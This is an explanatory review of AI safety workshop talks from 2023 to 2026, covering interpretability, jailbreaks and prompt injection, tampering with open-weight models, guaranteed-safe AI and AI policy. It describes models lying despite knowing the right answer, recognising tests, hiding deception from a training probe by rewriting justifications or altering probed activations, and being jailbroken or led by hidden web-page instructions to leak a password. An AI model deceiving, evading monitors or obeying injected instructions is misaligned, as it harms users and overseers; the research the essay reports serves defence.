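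Geiger's deeper objection was that sparse autoencoders learn only from activations as they normally occur, which he compared to doing science without experiments. An audience member replied that observation should be enough because nothing in a neural network is hidden. Geiger answered that the training data don't show what the network would do if someone changed its activations.

He preferred to test explanations by making such changes. Suppose a researcher thinks a network that adds three numbers starts by adding the first two. The network should then store a first sum of 3 when given 1, 2 and 3, and a first sum of 9 when given 4, 5 and 6. If the researcher has found where the network stores this sum, copying the 9 into the first run should change the answer from 6 to 12.

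In *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, a talk at the same workshop, Zou (2024) objected that work on small parts of small models had little effect on how anyone monitors real systems. Zou suggested starting from behaviour instead, much as physicists predict a gas's pressure from its temperature and volume without tracking each molecule. Researchers prompt a model to show some behaviour, record its activations, look for a pattern that goes with it, then use that pattern to monitor or steer the model.

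Zou's main example was honesty. On a test of common misconceptions, models often gave wrong answers even though their activations indicated the right ones. Steering the models towards honesty reduced this mismatch. Zou concluded that the models were often lying, but this goes further than the evidence. As Geiger pointed out, a probe measures what information the activations contain, and a model may not be using all of it.

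### Nanda's change of approach

By December 2025, Nanda had come to agree with much of this. In his San Diego talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he said that his team had spent the first half of 2024 trying to improve sparse autoencoders' scores on measures such as how well they rebuilt activations, and that he had learned little from it. The team then tried the autoencoders on practical tasks and found them good at suggesting unexpected explanations. But when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, probes and steering worked better, almost exactly as Geiger had predicted fourteen months earlier.

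Nanda's other evidence came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers told the model in some prompts that it was in a test and in others that it was talking to a real user, then compared its activations. Subtracting the difference seemed to stop the model from recognising that it was in a test. Nanda said that years of detailed reverse-engineering had contributed nothing to this.

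This may be the kind of setting Geiger had been looking for, since a model that suspects it is being tested has little reason to believe a prompt that says otherwise. But Nanda did not say how Sonnet behaved after the steering, so although the example shows that the method was useful, it does not show how much misbehaviour the tests had missed.

Nanda's team now starts with a goal for future models, such as stopping them from recognising tests, and picks a related task that it can measure on current models. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they look for a task that shows whether they have found anything true and useful. Nanda published this approach the day before the talk.

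Simple methods have also spread to products. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes". *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of new papers, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use probes as a first check for jailbreaks that takes little compute.

### The case for ambitious work

Olah gave the main argument for full reverse-engineering in 2023, well before Nanda's change of approach. People want to know that a model will not deliberately do some harmful thing in any situation. Tests can't establish that, because they cover only some situations. A complete account of the model's features might establish it, by showing that none of them could contribute to the behaviour. Olah admitted that researchers were nowhere near this, but thought it might be extremely hard rather than impossible. Biologists, after all, kept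 trying to understand cells despite their complexity.

Nanda's tasks cover only problems that researchers have thought of, so they do not replace that kind of assurance. But he already doubted in 2024 that interpretability could provide anything close to proof. Olah makes a stronger case that a complete account would be valuable than that anyone can produce one.

Two talks in Seoul in July 2026 showed that simple methods have limits as well. According to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, Geiger argued that models store concepts in curved, multidimensional shapes. Most interpretability work assumes that each concept is a single direction in the activations, as does the steering recipe above. In 2024 Nanda thought this assumption might be only partly true, but he had seen no evidence of important exceptions. Geiger wants researchers to record each concept's shape and test what it does in the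 model. That is too slow to do by hand, so he hopes AI agents will do much of it.

The other talk was by Chris Cundy of FAR.AI, who studied the effects of using a probe to punish deception during training. A stronger penalty mostly taught models to hide their deception. Some wrote justifications for cheating, while others changed the activations the probe read. At some settings, though, models trained with the probe did honest work where models trained without it cheated. So probes can help train honest models, but developers can no longer rely on a probe to check a model they have trained against it. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* lists an earlier talk on the same research by Stefan Heimersheim of Google DeepMind.

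### Kolter's jailbreak and Carlini's warning

Robustness talks started from a much lower point. In *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, given in New Orleans in December 2023, Kolter (2023) asked ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, how to hotwire a car, and it refused. When he added a string of odd-looking text to the end of the request, it wrote a tutorial. His group had published the attack that summer, after using a computer search to find strings that worked on open-weight models. Many of those strings also worked on closed models.

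Kolter admitted that a questionable guide to hotwiring was not much of a threat. He worried more about language models inside larger systems, where they read text from strangers. Attackers can hide instructions in that text, a technique called prompt injection. Models that check content for safety are vulnerable too. On the day Meta released one such model, Llama Guard, Kolter's group got it to label harmful requests as safe.

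Seven months later, in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini (2024) told the Vienna workshop that ten years of research and more than 9,000 papers had produced no good defence against a similar problem in image recognition. Changes to a photo of a cat that are too small for people to see can make a model label it guacamole. The best defence results had barely improved since 2020. Carlini showed a defence from a leading security conference that appeared to work perfectly. When he changed one character in the defence's own test code, the model's accuracy under attack fell to 5%.

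Carlini expected language models to be worse than image models in one respect, because no formula can determine whether an answer gives dangerous help. An image label is either right or wrong, so a computer can search automatically for inputs that cause mistakes. Gleave asked whether text might be easier to defend than images, since there are far fewer possible inputs. Carlini thought it might, but said nobody would be able to tell. He could check an image defence in two days and knew of no one who could do the same for a language model.

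### Would reasoning or scale help?

Speakers in Santa Cruz that October considered whether better models would solve the problem without special defences. In *Paradigms and Robustness*, Wei (2024) thought that reasoning before answering would help a lot. As a graduate student, Wei had found that jailbreaks work because a model's training to be helpful can conflict with its training to be safe, and because its safety training covers far fewer kinds of text than it can understand. A model that answers at once has to make sense of a strange request, follow it and judge its safety at the same time, while one that reasons first can consider whether it should answer.

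Wei, who had joined the team behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks much better than GPT-4o. It still had trouble where the safety rules were unclear, for example with questions about how people did harmful things in the past.

Gleave (2024), in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, was more doubtful about how much size helps. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), a study FAR.AI had published three months earlier, tested models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters on six tasks, such as spotting spam. Each task had two possible answers, so it was clear whether an attack had succeeded. On spam, attacks succeeded about 90% of the time against the smallest models and 10% against the largest. That is a modest improvement for a model nearly a thousand times bigger, and on some tasks larger models did little better than smaller ones.

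Training models on examples of attacks worked better. Doubling the computation used for this training roughly doubled the computation an attacker needed. But defenders started from a much higher level, so they still needed orders of magnitude more computation than attackers.

These results are consistent with Wei's, because Gleave's models answered without reasoning. However, later talks were less encouraging about reasoning. *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* reports that Siva Reddy of McGill University found the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 easy to jailbreak, and that Baoyuan Wu showed how attackers can make such models skip steps in their analysis.

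Zou reported better results from circuit breaking, a defence based on model internals. It finds the activations that lead to harmful answers and trains the model to break off when they appear. Zou's company, Gray Swan AI, invited the public to attack 25 models. People jailbroke all the models without this defence within about an hour, but some models with it had still not been jailbroken after a month. Attackers could use only prompts, however, and Zou expected that someone who could retrain the models would get past the defence.

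### Tampering as a test

Retraining is one form of tampering, in which an attacker changes a model's parameters or activations directly. In Singapore in April 2025, Stephen Casper argued that resistance to tampering should be a top priority. According to *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025*, his argument was based on findings that tampering brought out harmful abilities more effectively than prompts did, and that when tampering failed, most other attacks failed too.

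This makes sense, because someone who can alter a model has more options than someone who can only prompt it. It also makes tampering a useful test for closed models, since a company can tamper with its own model to look for dangers that prompts have not revealed. But a model that is vulnerable to tampering may still resist prompts, as Zou's did. Resistance to tampering is also weak evidence that a model will resist prompt injection, where an attacker may only want the model to misuse its ordinary abilities, for instance by sending a private file to the wrong person.

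### How long safeguards held in 2025

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had spent two years attacking models from most of the leading companies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that the institute had broken every model it tried. The team was looking for universal jailbreaks, which are reusable methods that reliably get accurate help with a harmful project over many exchanges. Davies measured safeguards by how long the team took to find a universal jailbreak.

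| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | about 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Other harmful requests and biological misuse, same model | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Latest models from different companies | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

Davies called the measure rough. The first comparison involves only two models. The team broke the older one with a public attack it already knew, so some of the increase reflects the difference between reusing an attack and finding a new one. That is still progress, because a developer has to block known attacks before anyone needs new ones.

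Davies credited the improvement to companies' investment in extra filters and safety training rather than to smarter models. In a public contest run with Gray Swan, models with higher scores on GPQA, a science test, were only slightly harder to break. The written summary of the talk gives an R² of 0.097, meaning that GPQA scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. This fits Gleave's finding that scale helps only a little. Companies concentrate their safety work on a few of the most dangerous subjects, which explains why a model can seem secure in its developer's report and then produce offensive text for users on the day of release.

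Companies cannot protect open-weight models in the same way, because anyone who downloads one can remove its filters or retrain it. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* reports that Casper found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, that people had deliberately retrained to remove their safeguards. This figure doesn't measure how many people use the models, and many may be versions of the same few originals. Casper also said that carefully selecting training data made models about ten times harder to tamper with. Even so, the best methods withstood only a few dozen to a couple of hundred steps of retraining, which is very little work for an attacker.

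### Agents as targets and attackers

Kolter's worry about models that read untrusted text became more pressing as companies gave models tools and access to private data. In 2024 Gleave described how a web page with hidden instructions made ChatGPT leak a password from a user's earlier conversations. Reddy reported in Singapore that models become more vulnerable when they work as agents. Several short talks in San Diego covered agents' security and privacy.

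Agents can also carry out attacks. In Singapore, Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois presented CVE-Bench. His group built it by recreating 40 pieces of software with real security flaws in isolated test environments. Agents succeeded in 10% of attempts when tested as if the flaws were not yet publicly known, compared with over 50% on earlier, less realistic benchmarks.

Eight months later in San Diego, Dawn Song of Berkeley presented results from two other benchmarks based on real vulnerabilities, BountyBench and CyberGym. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* gives a 67% success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more attempts. The jump from 10% to 67% does not measure progress, because the tasks were different and extra attempts raise the score. But extra attempts are realistic for an attacker, who needs only one to work, while defenders have to fix every flaw. Song used this to argue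 for code mathematically proved to be secure.

### Closed and open-weight models in 2026

By July 2026, the gap between closed and open-weight models had widened. In Seoul, Kellin Pelrine of FAR.AI said that closed models had become much harder to jailbreak over the previous year, and that most of the remaining work was engineering and getting every company to adopt good defences. Gleave reported that FAR.AI's testers now rarely managed a complete jailbreak of a leading closed model, but they often got through every layer of protection except one, so a single new technique could still defeat the system.

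Open-weight models fared very differently. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* reports Pelrine's finding that a person with no expertise could get a version with no safeguards of Google's Gemma 4 in about fifteen minutes. A public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model still worked on DeepSeek-V4.

Carlini's warning has therefore held up better for open-weight models than for closed ones. The image researchers he described had tried to stop attackers with full access to the model, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model has that access. Companies with closed models have an easier task because they can add filters, watch for misuse and fix weaknesses after release.

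Pelrine still saw some hope for open-weight models. GPT-5.5 resists jailbreaks well without outside filters, which suggests developers can train resistance into a model itself. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, presented a way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Her group removed material on biological weapons from the training data. The resulting models did much worse on a biosecurity test, and putting the knowledge back took over ten times as much effort as undoing any other safeguard.

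Biderman thought this would work for little beyond chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The knowledge has to be separate from what the model needs for other work, and hard to reconstruct from what remains. Attackers may also use other models to recover the missing knowledge. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes research in which retraining open-weight models only on harmless answers from protected leading models closed up to 71% of the gap in harmful ability.

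## How did talks on safety guarantees and government policy change?

Speakers on guaranteed safe AI wanted either a proof that a system is safe or a reliable limit on its chance of causing harm, because a model that withstands a month of test attacks may still fail against the next one. In 2023 and 2024, they hoped to provide such guarantees for AI systems in general. By December 2025, some were pursuing a new kind of AI that only makes predictions, while others had the narrower goal of proving properties of ordinary software. Governance talks tended to follow the news, moving from the first calls for regulation to the details of the EU's AI Act.

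### Two proposals in New Orleans

Bengio (2023), in *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, worried about AI systems that are confidently wrong. Suppose a robot must choose between two doors, and two theories fit everything it has seen equally well. Under the first theory, people die if the robot goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. Under the second, it gets cake if it goes left, and nothing happens if it goes right. If the robot picks one theory at random, it has a 25% chance of killing people, because half the time it will pick the second theory and go left, and half of those times the first theory will be true. If it considers both theories, it sees a 50% chance of deaths on the left and none on the right, so it goes right.

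Bengio's safety rule works the same way. The system estimates the probability that an action will cause harm, averaged over every theory that fits the data and weighted by how likely each one is. If that probability is above a threshold, the system doesn't take the action.

A real system would have far too many theories to list, so Bengio's group trains a neural network to sample them. Each theory's score, R, is its prior plausibility times the probability it gives to the data. R is easy to compute for any one theory, but S, the sum of all the scores, is hard to compute. The network learns an estimate of S and a sampling probability, π, for each theory, and training pushes it towards π × S = R. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, a network that satisfied this equation for every theory would sample each one with exactly the right probability. More computing power should bring the network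 closer to this, and so make the system safer.

So far the group had done this only for fairly small problems, and a network could still miss the true theory. Bengio therefore settled for a weaker guarantee that covers every theory people have written down. An action that passed might still cause a disaster, but one that no human would have foreseen.

*Provably safe systems* (2023), a paper by MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, argues that people could trust machines whose safety proofs a computer can check. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) described a process in which a person writes a specification, and a powerful AI writes both a tool and a proof that the tool meets the specification. Nobody has to trust or understand the AI, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A proof checker can be as short as 350 lines of Python.

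Tegmark gave the example of a network his group trained to add binary numbers. The group automatically turned what the network had learned into Python code and proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those not in the training data. He called this a toy example. Addition is also unusually easy to specify, since everyone agrees on what correct addition is.

### The three parts of a guarantee

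In April 2024, FAR.AI held a workshop for researchers who, according to its *Past Events* page, had arrived at similar ideas independently. It led to a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose co-authors include Bengio, Tegmark and Omohundro. They define a guaranteed safe system by three parts, which are easiest to see in one of their own examples, a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA:

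- The world model describes how the relevant part of the world works. Here, it describes how a molecule's structure relates to disease.
- The safety specification says which effects are acceptable. The system must reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or toxin, and accept useful ones.
- The verifier works out whether the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. It checks that each sequence's risk stays below a cautious limit.

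The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. Either way, it depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a hypothetical error rate of 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time, watching for signs that the world model is wrong, and having a trustworthy backup ready to take over.

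They also considered the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They replied that an AI able to carry out an elaborate plan against humanity would have to predict the world well, so good enough models must be possible. But such a model might exist only inside a neural network that nobody can read. According to the paper, a model of human behaviour is unlikely to be both highly accurate and interpretable. The paper suggests listing a range of things people might do and checking that the system is safe for all of them.

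### Russell's case for safety by design

Stuart Russell of Berkeley, another co-author, made the argument in Vienna that July. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) called "making AI safe" a conceptual trap, because it treats AI systems like a landed alien spaceship that people must somehow make harmless. He wanted developers to build systems from parts they understand, as engineers do with aircraft and nuclear power plants.

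Companies say they can't make high-confidence statements about safety, and Russell blamed their choice of technology. He compared them to an imaginary aviation industry that had bred giant birds to carry passengers instead of building aeroplanes. The regulator asks for evidence of safety, but the birds keep eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean, so the industry lobbies to abolish the rules.

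Russell proposed starting with red lines, because "safe" is too vague to prove. Red lines are clearly unacceptable acts, such as an AI system copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers. Developers would have to prove that their systems won't cross them, and computer chips would run only software that came with a proof. He also included advising terrorists on biological weapons, which is much harder to define, for the reason Carlini gave at the same workshop.

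Russell admitted that his alternatives were not ready to replace ChatGPT. One was the assistance game, in which a machine has to help people but is uncertain what they want. The machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, because if they want to, that suggests it is about to do something they don't want.

### Hatfield-Dodds's objections

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024) told the Santa Cruz workshop that supporters of formal verification were overstating what it could do for AI safety. Hatfield-Dodds likes the method, which uses mathematical proof to check software, and maintains Hypothesis, a software testing tool with about a million users.

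His first objection was that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can handle. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact would make the proof easier but irrelevant, because rounding causes real bugs. Dalrymple and colleagues partly answered this by proposing to verify each of the network's outputs rather than the network itself.

That answer relies on a world model, and Hatfield-Dodds's second objection was that someone would still have to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. He singled out Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove their products safe for humans. Biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and he thought the proposal would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.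 *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a longer critique, adds that even complete scientific rules would not be enough without accurate data on the starting conditions.

Finally, he doubted that verified tools could replace general AI. Machine learning would still do some jobs better, and anyone could turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers.

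Omohundro replied online that computer science had been through a similar dispute in 1979, when three leading researchers published an attack on formal methods. In his view, it set the subject back by decades. That history is a good reason not to dismiss proofs about programs, but it has little bearing on biology. The position paper contains a more direct reply, that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world and that using a world model at least makes them explicit.

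Both sides have a point, because how much a proof adds depends on the problem. A proof adds little for DNA, where nearly all the uncertainty is in the biology, but it adds a lot for software, where the world model can be as simple as a list of allowed inputs and a description of what an attacker can do.

### Bengio's predictor without goals

Bengio kept the more ambitious aim but proposed a different kind of AI. In New Orleans he had briefly described an AI "pure scientist" that only explains data, though he thought people would also need AI agents to defend them against hostile ones. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) told the Singapore workshop that such a system could monitor and restrain agents. By December 2025 he had founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build it.

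Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, explained how Scientist AI would learn to tell facts from claims. Today's language models learn to imitate what people write, whether or not it is true. Bengio would first convert the training data into statements that are all true. He would enter a proved theorem as a fact, but a tweet or a claim in a scientific paper as "someone wrote this". In Seoul, Iulian Serban of LawZero gave the example of a Reddit post claiming that vaccines cause autism, which the system would store as a fact about the person who posted it.

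Few statements are certain enough to count as facts. The model learns from the rest by explaining why someone wrote each one, and one possible explanation is that the statement is true. Users phrase their questions in the form reserved for facts, so that the model gives its own view instead of imitating a person's.

The resulting guarantee is one-sided. The model may omit something it has learned, but if it rates a statement as true with high confidence, people can trust that statement. Future harm is uncertain, so they would ask whether the probability of harm falls within a given range, and would not go ahead if the model's answer was uncertain. The guarantee holds only in the limit, as data and computing power increase. When asked what might go wrong, Bengio said he could not completely rule out that the model's statements would come to differ from their ordinary meaning.

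The design also depends on separating intelligence from agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. Bengio used the game of Go to argue that this is possible. If about one move in a hundred is good and a player needs a hundred good moves to win, random play wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. He argued that predictors that skilfully pursue a goal are just as rare among all possible predictors, so training is very unlikely to produce one by accident.

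But training can find winning Go strategies that a random search would be very unlikely to find, because it rewards winning. Bengio's argument therefore works only if training never rewards the predictor for influencing the world. He would keep it from interacting with the world during training and would not train it to reduce the errors it makes after release. He thought this was feasible, but Serban acknowledged in Seoul that the separation is an unproven assumption. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* also mentions a LawZero paper in which the system became more honest as it became more capable. That is encouraging, although an honest system can still have goals.

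Many users will want AI that takes actions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, LawZero proposes putting any necessary agency in separate code that people can inspect and the predictor can block. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he also hopes to train agents with similar guarantees.

### Verified code

In a second talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposed that companies use their most powerful neural networks to discover new methods and write them up as verified software, rather than deploying the networks themselves. In this approach, which he calls vericoding, a person writes the specification and an AI writes both the code and a proof that the code meets it. AI systems succeeded at 82% of vericoding tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. On the easier task of proving that existing code meets its specification, the success rate had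 risen from 68% to 96% in a year. His group was also verifying the messaging app Signal.

Dawn Song's work on AI hackers led her to verified code. According to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, she argued that fixing flaws after someone finds them can't keep up with automated attacks.

Formal verification is very slow without AI. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. In 2023 Tegmark predicted that AI would revolutionise formal verification, and the rising success rates give that prediction some support.

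But a proof about code covers only what its specification mentions. For example, a proof that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size doesn't cover longer inputs or show that the program gives the right answers. It also doesn't make an AI system that uses the program safe, since an agent can delete the wrong files with bug-free code. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, an essay by a supporter of formal methods, explicitly rejects the idea of writing alignment into a specification and proving that an AI meets it.

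Progress in vericoding therefore supports Tegmark's and Song's arguments for securing software, an aim Hatfield-Dodds also favoured. It gives much weaker support to Tegmark's larger plan, because companies still sell neural networks that act directly as agents.

### From a national registry to the AI Act

None of the talk titles listed for the San Francisco workshop, held three months after ChatGPT's release, concerned government policy. By the New Orleans workshop, the White House had issued an executive order on AI, and EU negotiators had just agreed on the AI Act.

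Bengio spent about a third of his New Orleans keynote on governance. He wanted several democracies to run a network of advanced AI labs that shared their work with each other. If one lab lost control of its AI, or a government seized it, the others would have comparable systems to respond with.

In *Building an Off Switch for AI* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, proposed a smaller first step. She argued that companies invest billions in large models because they expect to sell them, so governments can slow development by controlling access to the market. A national agency would register models at roughly the level of GPT-4 and above. Developers would tell the agency in confidence about each model's training data, computing power, capabilities, test results and safeguards. Selling, buying or giving away an unregistered model would be illegal.

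Customers and banks would do much of the enforcement, just as employers already have to check work permits. If a model turned out to be dangerous, the agency could remove it from the register, which is the off switch in the title. The agency could later require particular tests, and the register would gradually become a licensing system. The scheme would work well for companies that need investors and paying customers, but less well for open-weight models, because a free download involves no payment for a bank to check.

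Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Vienna workshop in *Governance for Advanced General-Purpose AI* that governments were mostly watching and waiting (Toner, 2024). She thought they lacked evidence, clear concepts and any consensus among experts. The EU's AI Act has special rules for "general purpose AI models with systemic risk", defined as those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The US executive order covered "dual-use foundation models" and set a threshold ten times higher. Neither governments nor companies had settled what tests to require.

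Toner asked researchers to collect early evidence of problems such as deception. The talks on oversight and evaluations show that they did, but the evidence did not settle the arguments. The following May, Toner (2025) listed three open questions in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*: how far current methods can go, how much AI can speed up AI research, and whether AI will remain a tool.

At Santa Cruz in October 2024, Hadfield chaired a session on policy in the US, the UK, the EU and China. Kwan Yee Ng described binding Chinese safety rules and pilot programmes in Beijing and Shanghai. Tan mentions an evening discussion of what went wrong with SB 1047, a California bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed and the governor had vetoed less than four weeks earlier. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and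 be able to shut their models down.

Six months later in Singapore, Mark Brakel spoke about company lobbying. *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* also lists a talk by Robin Staes-Polet on how the AI Act covers agents, given about three months before the act's rules for general-purpose models took effect. Companies had begun to sell agents that could use a web browser, and Alan Chan proposed dealing with agents' failures through "agent infrastructure", which means shared systems outside the agents, such as IDs that link each agent to a responsible person.

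Shayne Longpre spoke at both workshops about outside testers, who can lose their accounts or face legal action if they look for flaws without a company's permission. In Santa Cruz he proposed a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research done in good faith, and in Singapore he proposed a way for testers to report the flaws they find.

In the only published governance talk from the San Diego workshop, Divya Siddarth drew on research in 70 countries to argue that democracy has to adapt before control of AI becomes too concentrated. Siddarth suggested personal AI agents that would represent people's views. The talk was not about a particular law.

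The table shows what has happened to the main laws and policies since. The EU dates for high-risk uses come from the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and the British entry from Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

| Law or policy | Workshops | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | New Orleans, Vienna | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
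| EU AI Act | New Orleans, Vienna, Santa Cruz, Singapore | Rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025; most rules for high-risk uses start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 1047 | Santa Cruz | Failed; a narrower law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 |
| Chinese rules on deepfakes and chatbots | Vienna, Santa Cruz | In force since 2023 |
| UK policy | Vienna, Santa Cruz | No dedicated AI law; the prime minister wants international principles first |

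Toner's complaint about unclear concepts still applied in 2026. In Seoul, Myuhng-Joo Kim of South Korea's AI safety institute said that governments base thresholds on computing power because it is easy to measure, although it is a poor guide to risk. A small specialised model can do real harm, and giving an ordinary model new tools can make it more dangerous. Kim wanted mandatory safety tests to depend on a model's abilities, autonomy and uses as well as its computing power.

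Outside testers had gained more access in the EU than in Britain. Stephen Casper told the same panel that the EU's AI Office can compel companies to cooperate and fine them, while the UK institute tests models only by invitation. Hadfield had argued in London for independent organisations to check AI systems against safety standards.

### Did the policy conference draw talks away?

Published governance talks fell between Singapore and San Diego, after FAR.AI's first policy conference in Washington. Washington events may have drawn speakers away from the workshops, and Toner's appearances are consistent with this. Her May 2025 talk was at the policy conference, and *When AGI Arrives, Will Journalists Be Ready?* reports that she also spoke at a FAR.AI event for journalists in Washington two weeks before the San Diego workshop. She is not on San Diego's public list.

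The conference may have drawn a few Washington speakers away from the workshops, but the London workshop is good evidence against a larger effect. It took place four weeks before the second Washington conference, yet *London Alignment Workshop 2026* describes at least six talks on laws, regulators or international rules. Two were by staff of the EU's AI Office, so location probably matters more than competition from another event. The San Diego workshop also included an unpublished conversation with Ben Buchanan.
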